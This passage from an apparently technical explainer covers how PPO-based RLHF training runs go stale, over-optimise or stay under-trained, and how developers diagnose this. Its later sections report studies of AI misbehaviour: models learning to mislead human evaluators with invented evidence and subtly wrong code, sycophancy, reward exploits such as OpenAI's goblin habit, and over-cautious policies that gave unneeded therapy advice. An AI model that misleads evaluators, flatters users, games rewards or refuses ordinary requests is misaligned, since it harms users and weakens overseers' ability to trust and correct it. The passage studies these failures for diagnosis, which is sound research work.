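Small changes in token probability compound over a response. Suppose a few updates have made every token in a 50-token summary 5% more probable. Each token's probability ratio is 1.05, well inside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the whole summary is now $1.05^{50} \approx 11.5$ times as probable as when the policy generated it. If every token had instead become 5% less probable, the summary would be about 0.08 times as probable.

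To estimate what the current policy would earn from old responses, an algorithm can weight each response by this ratio. A batch in which a few responses have huge weights contains much less information than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If all 512 responses in a batch have equal weights, the effective sample size is 512. If one has a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, it is about 36, and that one response largely decides the direction of the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts the noisier updates that come with stale data. Their remedy includes lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

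PPO's token-by-token clipping limits this effect, but it also means that later passes train the model on fewer tokens. Clipping doesn't pull a token's probability back once it has moved too far in the direction that improves the objective. Because all tokens share the network's weights, an update for one token can push another further out of range.

The alternative objective of Çağatan and colleagues addresses this directly. For each token it maximises

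$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

with $\rho$ the probability ratio, $A$ the advantage and $\varepsilon$ the allowed change. For a positive advantage, the slope is $A - A(\rho-1)/\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $\rho = 1 + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at a ratio of 1.4 has a slope of $-A$, so the objective pulls it back as hard as it first pushed it up. Under clipping the slope at 1.4 is zero.

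The experiments tested both objectives by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with up to 16 passes (called "iterations" in the paper) over each batch. The clipped runs used GRPO, and the reward depended on whether answers were correct. The KL penalty was zero by default.

GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The runs with the penalty lasted longer, but two of the three base models still broke down at 16 passes.

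A second set of runs separated reuse from the number of updates. Eight updates can come from splitting a batch into eight minibatches and going over it once, so that each update uses responses the policy has not yet learned from, or from going over the undivided batch eight times, so that every update uses the same responses. Splitting the batch up to eight ways did not cause a collapse by itself, but training became unstable at around eight passes. Training with four passes was stable on an undivided batch but could collapse when the batch was also split. The InstructGPT run used eight minibatches and a single pass, which is the less destabilising way to get eight updates.

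Some developers may take "train for more epochs" as advice to make more passes over each batch. If the policy then starts writing nonsense, the cause may be stale data. Developers who don't check whether the proxy reward has also fallen could easily mistake this for over-optimisation.

### How much stale data a run can tolerate

Stale data also occurs in runs that use each response only once. Many large systems are asynchronous, so some processors generate responses while others are still training on earlier ones. The responses are already a few updates old when training on them begins.

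Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, studied training on old responses with learned reward models. Of the algorithms they tested, online DPO tolerated old responses best. Unlike the DPO runs of Rafailov and colleagues, it samples new responses during training. Larger policies tolerated old responses better than smaller ones. In an instruction-following test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model asynchronously 40% faster than by alternating between generating responses and training, with no loss in final performance. Further attempts to save computation reduced performance somewhat.

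Milder staleness can also look like under-training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes experiments on mathematical reasoning that trained only on responses at most $k$ policy versions old. Larger values of $k$ slowed early learning, most clearly at $k = 8$. A run on stale data can therefore end with more left to learn than a run of the same length on fresh data, and either more steps or fresher responses might help.

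There is no general limit on the number of updates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), stability depends on the learning rate as well as on staleness. All 12 runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at four learning rates with three random seeds each, stayed stable for 500 steps at a staleness setting of 32. The objective also matters. The method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) kept a small Qwen model's accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% after 8,000 updates, whether the policy that wrote the responses was refreshed every 8 updates or every 128. The figure of around eight passes comes from only one set of GRPO runs, and a developer using a lower learning rate could perhaps go well beyond it.

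These results concern speed and stability, so they don't show whether reuse makes an exploit more or less common. Extra passes would probably move the policy further with each PPO step, as long as training stays stable. An exploit would then spread or disappear in fewer steps, whichever it was going to do anyway.

### Separating speed from the ceiling

A developer who wants to know whether more training would help needs to tell a policy that learns slowly from one that is close to its limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, do this by fitting a curve to the part of the run already complete:

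$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited training. $A$ no longer stands for the advantage. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Two hypothetical runs show why the distinction matters. Both start at a score of 0.20 with $B = 1$. The fast run has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its total gain in 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). The slow run has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its total gain.

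| GPU-hours | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

At 5,000 GPU-hours, both runs score 0.45. Unlimited further training would add 0.05 to the fast run and 0.15 to the slow one, so the same score can come from a nearly finished run or a badly under-trained one. Gains also take more computation late in a run. With $B = 1$, a policy reaches 90% of its possible gain at 9 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 95% at 19 times, so going from 90% to 95% takes more computation than reaching 90%.

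Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, starting from an algorithm close to GRPO with no KL penalty. They lengthened training by making more passes over the prompts, sampling new responses each time. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's success rate on 1,000 held-out problems. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate over the second half.

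They also tested which settings change the speed of training and which change its ceiling. Two ways of handling slightly old responses had similar ceilings, but one approached its ceiling much faster. The software that wrote the responses and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different token probabilities. In another comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who saw the lower curve level off could have trained much longer without closing that gap.

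In RLHF, the reward model partly limits how well the policy can perform. Zheng and colleagues report as a main finding that the reward model's quality directly determines how good the policy can become. If that is right, a low plateau is more often a reason to collect better preference data than to train for more steps.

However, the ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only late in training, far beyond where most runs with limited computation end. The paper compares the curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling and rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the observed part of the runs with an average $R^2$ above 0.99.

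Scores from around $C_{\text{mid}}$ give little information about the ceiling $A$. The curve there is almost a straight line when plotted against the natural logarithm of $C$, and its slope, $B(A - R_0)/4$, depends only on the product of $B$ and the possible gain $A - R_0$. A possible gain of 0.4 with $B = 1$ gives the same slope as a possible gain of 0.8 with $B = 0.5$. In mathematics, predictions from both curves were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, while those for coding and planning varied more. A fitted curve can therefore help a developer decide whether to double a run, but it is a much weaker guide to what ten times the training would do.

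The curve also can't bend downwards. That is a small problem in mathematics, where a correct answer is close to what developers want, but a serious one with a learned reward or a rubric. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, for example, a developer relying on a curve fitted to the proxy score would have had reason to continue training long after the gold score had peaked.

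## Human judgements and behaviour tests at successive stages of training

Gold scores and fitted curves both depend on a program's estimate of quality. People can judge responses directly, and a behaviour test can count how often one habit appears without estimating quality. Both methods are slow and expensive, so these studies compare fewer policies than the gold-score experiments. But they can show whether people notice when a policy exploits its reward, and whether a habit existed before PPO began.

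### Summaries at increasing KL

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained several policies against one reward model and varied the KL penalty. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The comparison is therefore between runs with different penalties, not between checkpoints of one run. Huang and colleagues later rebuilt this OpenAI system with the same million responses and four inner epochs.

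People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With further optimisation, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the predicted and actual preferences became anti-correlated, so policies with higher reward model scores produced summaries that people liked less.

Stiennon and colleagues show the downturn on a graph but don't state the KL at which it began. A policy at 250 nats was well past it. Three other policies trained against the same reward model had KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, so halving the coefficient multiplied the KL by five. The final policies, trained against newer reward models, ended at 14 and 18 nats. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

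For a 48-token summary, the longest the task allowed, 250 nats is about 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy. The printed samples still give the rough gist of each post, but they repeat the same odd phrases. Many contain the invented word "thoghtwise" or a variant, and most end with a plea for help ("pls halp").

The reward may well have encouraged the begging. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the 250-nat policy, scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 25% of the time, but it scored a post's title written twice above the title written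 once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

People do notice gross exploitation, but smaller differences between good policies are harder for them to judge. When labellers compared two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, they agreed 71% of the time. After PPO, they agreed 60% of the time, though with a standard error of 6 points. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%, a drop well outside the noise. Comparing two late checkpoints can therefore take many labels. For the usual 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one of them 55% of the time, an evaluator needs about 780 comparisons. Detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900.

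### Two reward models from two halves of the data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a check that needs no new human judgements during training. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. PPO maximised the score from the first model, while the second scored the same policy throughout training without influencing it.

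The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 sampled responses. After that, the first model scored the policy higher on average than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The gap reveals exploitation because some of a reward model's errors come from the particular comparisons it learned from. Write the two scores as

$$r_1 = g + c + u_1, \qquad r_2 = g + c + u_2$$

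where $g$ is the true reward, $c$ is the error that both models make, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the errors peculiar to each. PPO can raise $r_1$ by raising any of its three parts. If it raises $u_1$, the second model's score has no reason to follow, so the gap measures how far the policy has exploited the first model's own errors. (The zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so the team first subtracted each model's average on a set of held-out responses.)

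The shared error $c$ cancels out of the gap between the two models' scores. Suppose the policy learns to write confident, inaccurate answers, and this lowers $g$ by 1 point, raises the shared error by 2.5 points and raises the first model's own error by 0.5. Then $r_1$ rises by 2 points and $r_2$ by 1.5. Both scores rise clearly although the answers have become worse, and the gap changes by only 0.5 points, too little to reveal much of the decline.

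Such shared errors are likely, since the same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data. Anthropic's team didn't expect the crowdworkers to check facts, and found that they often preferred responses containing broken web links. The team's reward models also scored a long, authoritative explanation of American presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, much higher than an honest "I don't know". People wrote that example to test the reward models, so it differed from the responses they were trained on, but splitting the data wouldn't expose this kind of error.

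A gap also doesn't prove that the true reward is falling, since selection for independent noise can produce one. The figure of 150,000 responses doesn't transfer easily to other runs. Each reward model had only half the data, which probably made its own errors larger. Responses were limited to 32 tokens, and training used two inner epochs per batch.

### What crowdworkers thought of the snapshots

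The same researchers also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a single run, the closest any of these studies comes to testing training length directly. The crowdworkers talked with two snapshots at once and chose the better response at each turn. Their preference for the trained policy grew considerably during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

A significant part of the shortfall came from a difference in the conversations, not from exploitation. During training, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the snapshots wrote every response. When the team had the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to people's choices. The rest of the shortfall includes real disagreement between the reward model and people.

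A policy can also be over-optimised in one respect and under-trained in another. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Anthropic's team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness while under-optimising for helpfulness. The policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the training comparisons on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but were still well within the usual range on requests for help.

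The team's explanation is that refusal is easy to learn, because a policy only has to recognise a harmful request and decline it, whereas helping people requires many skills. The comparisons also contained no examples of sophisticated refusals, because crowdworkers in those conversations had picked the more harmful response at each turn. More steps on the same mixture of prompts might have improved helpfulness, but the policy could not have learned to refuse more thoughtfully from this data. The team instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. Their diagnosis is based on where the scores lay, not on a measured fall in the true reward.

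Users sometimes blame too much training, the opposite of what learners on the course forum guessed. Lambert recounts that in 2023 people blamed "too much RLHF" when chat models refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Linux process. He thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate, because developers' data guidelines determined the balance between refusing and helping, and system prompts also affected the answers.

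### Approval that rises without correctness

Human judgement is a poor substitute for the true reward if the policy also learns to exploit the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers. One model chose between two answers to each question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO.

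For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of task and the other on general preferences between chatbots' responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

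They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the responses from before and after PPO, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers ten minutes per program. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong responses approved, before → after |
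|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the comparison uses the same items. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after PPO.

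The evaluators put no less effort into judging outputs from after PPO. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO (558 seconds, compared with 540). These programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program from after PPO passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program, but it was the only one of the two that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

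When Wen and colleagues trained with actual correctness as the reward, the model's correctness improved and its wrong responses misled people far less often. The algorithm could therefore find better responses when they earned a higher reward, so too little PPO training is an unlikely explanation for the flat correctness under the flawed rewards. It is still possible, since the model might learn the same skills more slowly from a flawed reward.

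The study compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether the misleading responses spread steadily or appeared late. It does show how a developer who treated human approval as the true reward could see it rise and wrongly conclude that the policy was still under-trained. A fall in approval, like the one Stiennon and colleagues found, is much better evidence of over-optimisation than a rise is of under-training, because a policy that exploits its judges should gain approval. To interpret a rise, a developer needs judges with more time or an independent check of the facts.

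### Habits that predate PPO

A finished model that flatters its users may have learned the habit during PPO or had it beforehand. Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They introduced the model to a user with particular views on politics, philosophy or language-technology research, then asked it a related multiple-choice question. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's views.

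Larger models were more sycophantic, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user on over 90% of the questions about philosophy and language research. Sycophancy was about as common with no RLHF as after varying numbers of RLHF steps, so the models had most likely learned it from pretraining on human-written text.

A third explanation for leftover exploitation, besides under-training and over-optimisation, is that the model inherited the behaviour from earlier training. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user before PPO and 42% afterwards. Someone testing only the finished model might attribute the whole 42% to PPO, although PPO added only 2 percentage points.

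An inherited habit fades only if the reward model scores it below the policy's average. If the habit has no effect on the score, the tilted policy keeps it at its original share however weak the KL penalty becomes. Perez and colleagues found that their reward model scored sycophantic answers higher, so more training should have increased sycophancy. It may have failed to increase because it was already near its ceiling on two of the three topics, or because the preference was weak compared with everything else the reward model scored.

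Later results are more mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that some forms of sycophancy became more common as Anthropic's model Claude 2 went through RLHF, though here too some sycophancy was present at the start.

Whether a behaviour looks inherited from before PPO also depends on what one counts. The question-answering models of Wen and colleagues invented evidence both before and after PPO. Before PPO, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. A test might have found little change in the number of invented quotations, but it would have found a large increase in how often they fooled people.

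### Developers' accounts of flattery and goblins

Developers rarely publish how an unwanted habit changed during training, but OpenAI has explained the causes of two. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update made the model flatter users excessively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's follow-up article, attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the new version, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved of wrong answers. The article supports a faulty reward as the cause, but it gives no measurements from successive points in the training run, so it doesn't show what more or less training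 would have done.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with later models. The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

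The company compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined. This is an exploit that adds to the score, because almost any playful answer can mention a goblin or gremlin.

OpenAI then tracked the words over the course of training. They became more common under the Nerdy prompt, and rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only under the prompt. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% of responses under the prompt might have come with a rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Further training on the same reward had made this exploit more common, which is good evidence against the removal claim in this case. It doesn't show over-optimisation, though, because the account has no measure of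 the true reward during the run and the models may have been improving in other ways.

Reused model responses also contributed. Developers often use a model's responses as examples for later supervised training, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

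A habit that reinforcement learning spread in one model can thus reach the next through supervised data, before any PPO step. Comparing the finished GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 can't show how much of the habit GPT-5.5 inherited and how much its own reinforcement learning added. To separate the two, we would need to count creature words in GPT-5.5's output just before its reinforcement learning began.

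## What training signals show when the true reward is unknown

Most teams have no gold reward model and can't pay people to compare every checkpoint. But they do have the metrics logged at each PPO step, such as proxy reward, KL and response length. These depend only on the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, so they can't measure the true reward. Teams can still use them to rule out some explanations, especially if someone also labels a few hundred responses.

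### Proxy reward and its plateaus

The program averages the reward model's scores over each batch. Many logs also include the average after subtracting the KL penalty, which PPO maximises.

A policy can earn a higher proxy reward by improving or by exploiting the reward model, so a rising reward is consistent with both under-training and over-optimisation. Zheng and colleagues logged ordinary PPO runs in which the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 saw a matching improvement in the responses. They conclude that reward and training loss don't show whether PPO is optimising correctly.

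The distribution of scores gives more information than the average. In the same runs, the distribution gradually developed a long tail. A batch where every response scores 1.4 has the same average as one where 95% score 1 and 5% score 9, but the few responses that score 9 in the second batch are worth reading.

A proxy reward can go flat because the policy has converged, or for other reasons, such as a learning rate that has decayed almost to zero. When the learning rate is that low, the clip fraction (the share of tokens whose probability ratio has left the clipping range) usually drops to zero.

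Another cause is a weak reward signal. Razin and colleagues showed that PPO learns slowly when nearly all the likely responses score about the same. To check for this, a team can sample perhaps eight responses to each of several prompts and compute the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. The spread over a whole batch is unsuitable because it includes differences between prompts. A small spread from the start suggests slow learning. If the spread was large at first and has since shrunk, the policy probably now gives much the same answer to a prompt every time.

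A strong KL penalty can also hold the reward flat, and the log offers a rough test for it. Along the tilted path, raising $\lambda$ increases the mean proxy reward at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ and the KL at a rate of $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{d\,\bar r}{d\,\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At the optimum for a penalty coefficient $\beta$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$, one more nat of drift would therefore add $\beta$ to the reward, exactly offsetting the added penalty. Suppose that $\beta = 0.05$ and the last 2 nats of drift raised the reward by 0.4 points. That is 0.2 points per nat, four times the penalty, so the objective can still improve. If they raised it by only 0.1 points, the gain per nat equals the penalty and more steps will change little. PPO follows the tilted path only loosely, so this comparison is a rough guide.

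Low KL with a steeply rising reward therefore suggests room to train only in the sense that PPO can still raise its own objective. An exploit that adds half a point to every summary would also make the reward curve steep. Low KL also doesn't mean that the policy has learned little. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, Zheng and colleagues' policy wrote significantly better responses at a KL of almost zero.

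### KL can fall while training continues

KL does not always rise as training goes on, so it doesn't reliably show how long a model has trained. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and helpful conversation (RLCD). The KL penalty coefficient was 0.04, and each run lasted 150 to 200 steps with 64 responses per step. KL usually fell in the second half of training.

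Singhal and colleagues explain that by then the policy has already optimised for reward, and the penalty pulls it back towards its starting point. This makes sense if the early updates also made changes that earned no reward, such as preferring one synonym to another. Later updates can undo those changes without lowering the reward.

A run in this phase is still learning, even if the proxy reward is flat. If the reward stays at 0.70 while KL falls from 20 nats to 15, the penalised objective rises by 0.2 with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The policy also passes through the same KL twice, while KL is rising and again while it is falling, so a KL of 15 nats doesn't identify a stage of training.

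Falling KL gives some support to a limited version of the removal claim. More steps can remove an odd behaviour if its KL penalty is larger than the reward it adds. But the behaviour that added the most reward in these runs, writing longer answers, remained. The WebGPT policy's answers averaged 100 tokens before PPO and 230 at the end of training.

Singhal and colleagues also tried runs of up to 400 steps and generally found no improvement in the proxy reward or in the preferences of a simulated judge. A 200-step run uses 12,800 responses, far fewer than the synthetic-feedback run described earlier. So a run with few responses isn't necessarily too short.

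### Noise in the KL estimate

Programs usually estimate KL by averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over a batch of sampled responses. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. When the two models are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL. At a true KL of 0.5 nats, the standard deviation is therefore about 1 nat, and roughly 30% of responses have a negative log-ratio. The standard error of the average is 0.25 nats with 16 responses and 0.04 nats with 512.

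A more precise way to estimate the KL is to compare the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, instead of only for the token the policy picked. This works because the KL of whole responses equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The method removes some of the noise but takes more memory, and the estimate still depends on which responses are in the batch.

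Rare behaviour makes this worse. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses are strange, each with a log-ratio of 100 nats. They contribute 1 nat to the true KL, but a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of them, and a single one raises the batch's KL estimate by about 1.6 nats. A spike in the KL log may therefore be the first sign of a new exploit, and the response behind it is easy to look up.

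Sampling noise can't explain the 29 nats that Fernando's run logged at its first step, because two identical models give a log-ratio of exactly zero for every response.

KL is summed over tokens, so it also rises with length. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 5 nats and a 230-token answer has 11.5. Dividing KL by length shows whether the policy's wording has drifted or its answers have only become longer.

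Comparing separate runs is even less reliable. Brown and colleagues trained policies under a range of penalty coefficients and plotted each final reward against the final KL. A policy allowed a larger KL should earn more reward, but the curves fell in places. They attributed this mainly to training noise, and they lacked the computing power for many repeats. If one run ends with slightly more reward at slightly less KL than another, that difference alone is weak evidence of which one needed more training steps.

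### Comparing the scores of exploits with the rest

The most informative check for leftover exploitation is to label a few hundred responses for a specific exploit, then compare the mean proxy reward of the responses that use it with the mean of the batch. More training steps should make the exploit rarer if those responses score below the batch mean, but more common if they score above it, which contradicts the claim that more training removes exploitation.

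Singhal and colleagues' results show how well this works for length. They generated eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. They then recorded average length before and after PPO:

| Preference data | Correlation of length with reward | Tokens before → after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |
| Stack | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
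| Stack, balanced for length | −0.09 | 203 → 148 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | about −0.3 | no increase |

PPO made responses longer where longer responses scored higher, and otherwise length fell or didn't rise. Responses also grew longer with seven more reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on altered versions of the data, all of which had positive correlations between length and reward. The correlation predicted the direction of change but not its size. One of the altered RLCD reward models had a correlation of only 0.43, yet its policy's responses grew to 112 tokens, longer than with the original RLCD reward model.

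The comparison has to be between responses to the same prompt, as it was here. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with ordinary responses scoring 3, and half are hard, with ordinary responses scoring 1. An exploit adds half a point on any prompt, but the policy uses it in 10% of responses to easy prompts and 50% of responses to hard ones. Across the whole batch, the exploiting responses average 1.83 and all responses average 2.15. Judging by these averages, training seems to be discouraging the exploit, although it raises the score on every prompt.

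The KL penalty also matters late in a run. PPO compares responses by their penalised score,

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and at the optimum this is the same for every response. Suppose that exploiting responses to a prompt score 2.5 with a log-ratio of 16 nats, and the others score 2.0 with a log-ratio of 8. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalised scores are 1.7 and 1.6, so the exploit is still spreading. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are 0.9 and 1.2, and it should retreat despite its higher raw score.

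Small samples are often not enough to tell whether exploiting responses score higher than others. If scores on the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, then 40 exploiting responses and 160 others give a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference, so a gap below about 0.35 could easily be chance. The result can also change as the policy's average score rises, and it shows only whether the share of exploiting responses is heading up or down, not the true reward.

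### Length, perplexity and entropy

Average response length is the easiest signal to log, and longer responses often account for much of the gain in reward. To measure how much, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token bins, and compared rewards within each bin. The weighted average of the differences in reward is the part of the gain that length doesn't explain. It made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

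The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before PPO were as long as the answers after it. With a stronger KL penalty, the two sets overlapped more in length, and the figure was 15%. The Stack figure may be high partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

Even a gain that comes almost entirely from length doesn't prove over-optimisation, since longer answers may be more informative. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the supervised model in 56% of simulated comparisons, nearly as often as ordinary PPO (58%). Any preference the judge had for long answers can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than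 the length-trained policy's (141 tokens, compared with 118).

Stable response length doesn't rule out reward exploitation either. When a policy was trained on harmlessness alone, its responses didn't get longer, but they eventually began to look strange.

Perplexity measures how predictable a policy's responses are under its own token probabilities. The program averages the negative log-probability of each token and takes the exponential, so a perplexity of 4 means the policy's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Entropy measures nearly the same thing using the policy's whole distribution at each position. For the policy's own unfiltered samples, the logarithm of perplexity estimates entropy per token, which is about 1.4 nats for a perplexity of 4.

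Zheng and colleagues looked for signals that separated good runs from bad ones. Policies that had collapsed into a fixed pattern wrote longer responses with lower perplexity, and their KL changed markedly around the time reward and human judgement began to diverge. Response length, perplexity and KL were more informative about the stability of training than the reward or the loss.

Low perplexity is hard to interpret on its own, however, because a policy that has learned the right answer is also more certain of it. Early in training, length and perplexity changed similarly under every variant Zheng and colleagues tried, including those that later stayed stable. Some settings looked steady for a while, but the same signals kept rising slowly, which Zheng and colleagues took to mean that a longer run would collapse too. These signals are much less useful for predicting a collapse than for detecting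 one that has already happened.

When entropy is near zero, further training will achieve little, even if much better responses exist. A policy can learn only from differences between the responses it samples, and there are then hardly any. Some developers add an entropy bonus to keep entropy from falling this low, but Zheng and colleagues found that the bonus was very sensitive to its settings and did not clearly improve on a KL penalty.

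### Outliers inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signal for detecting unusual responses directly. It uses a reward model, InfoRM, that first compresses each response into a vector. The training objective favours vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information they keep about the response.

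They then ask how far a response's vector $s$ lies from those of the reference policy's responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

This measures distance in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the reference vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A response 1 unit from the mean has a distance of 1 if it differs in the first direction and 10 if it differs in the second.

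If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each distance has a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01, which in two dimensions means a distance above about 3.03. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

They tested this on four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 flagged responses as exploiting if they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. The flagged responses lay much further from the reference responses than the other PPO responses did. When PPO optimised an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy also declined markedly late in training, which fits the pattern of over-optimisation. If more training removed exploitation,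 MOP should have fallen.

Miao and colleagues recommend MOP as a trigger for early stopping and as a guide for choosing settings, and they report that tests support both uses. At a cut-off of 0.01, about 1% of the reference policy's own responses would count as outliers even if the normal distribution held exactly. The true figure is probably higher, because they discard the most extreme reference responses before estimating the spread. To set the trigger, a team should therefore first compute MOP on fresh responses from the reference policy, then look for a rise above that level.

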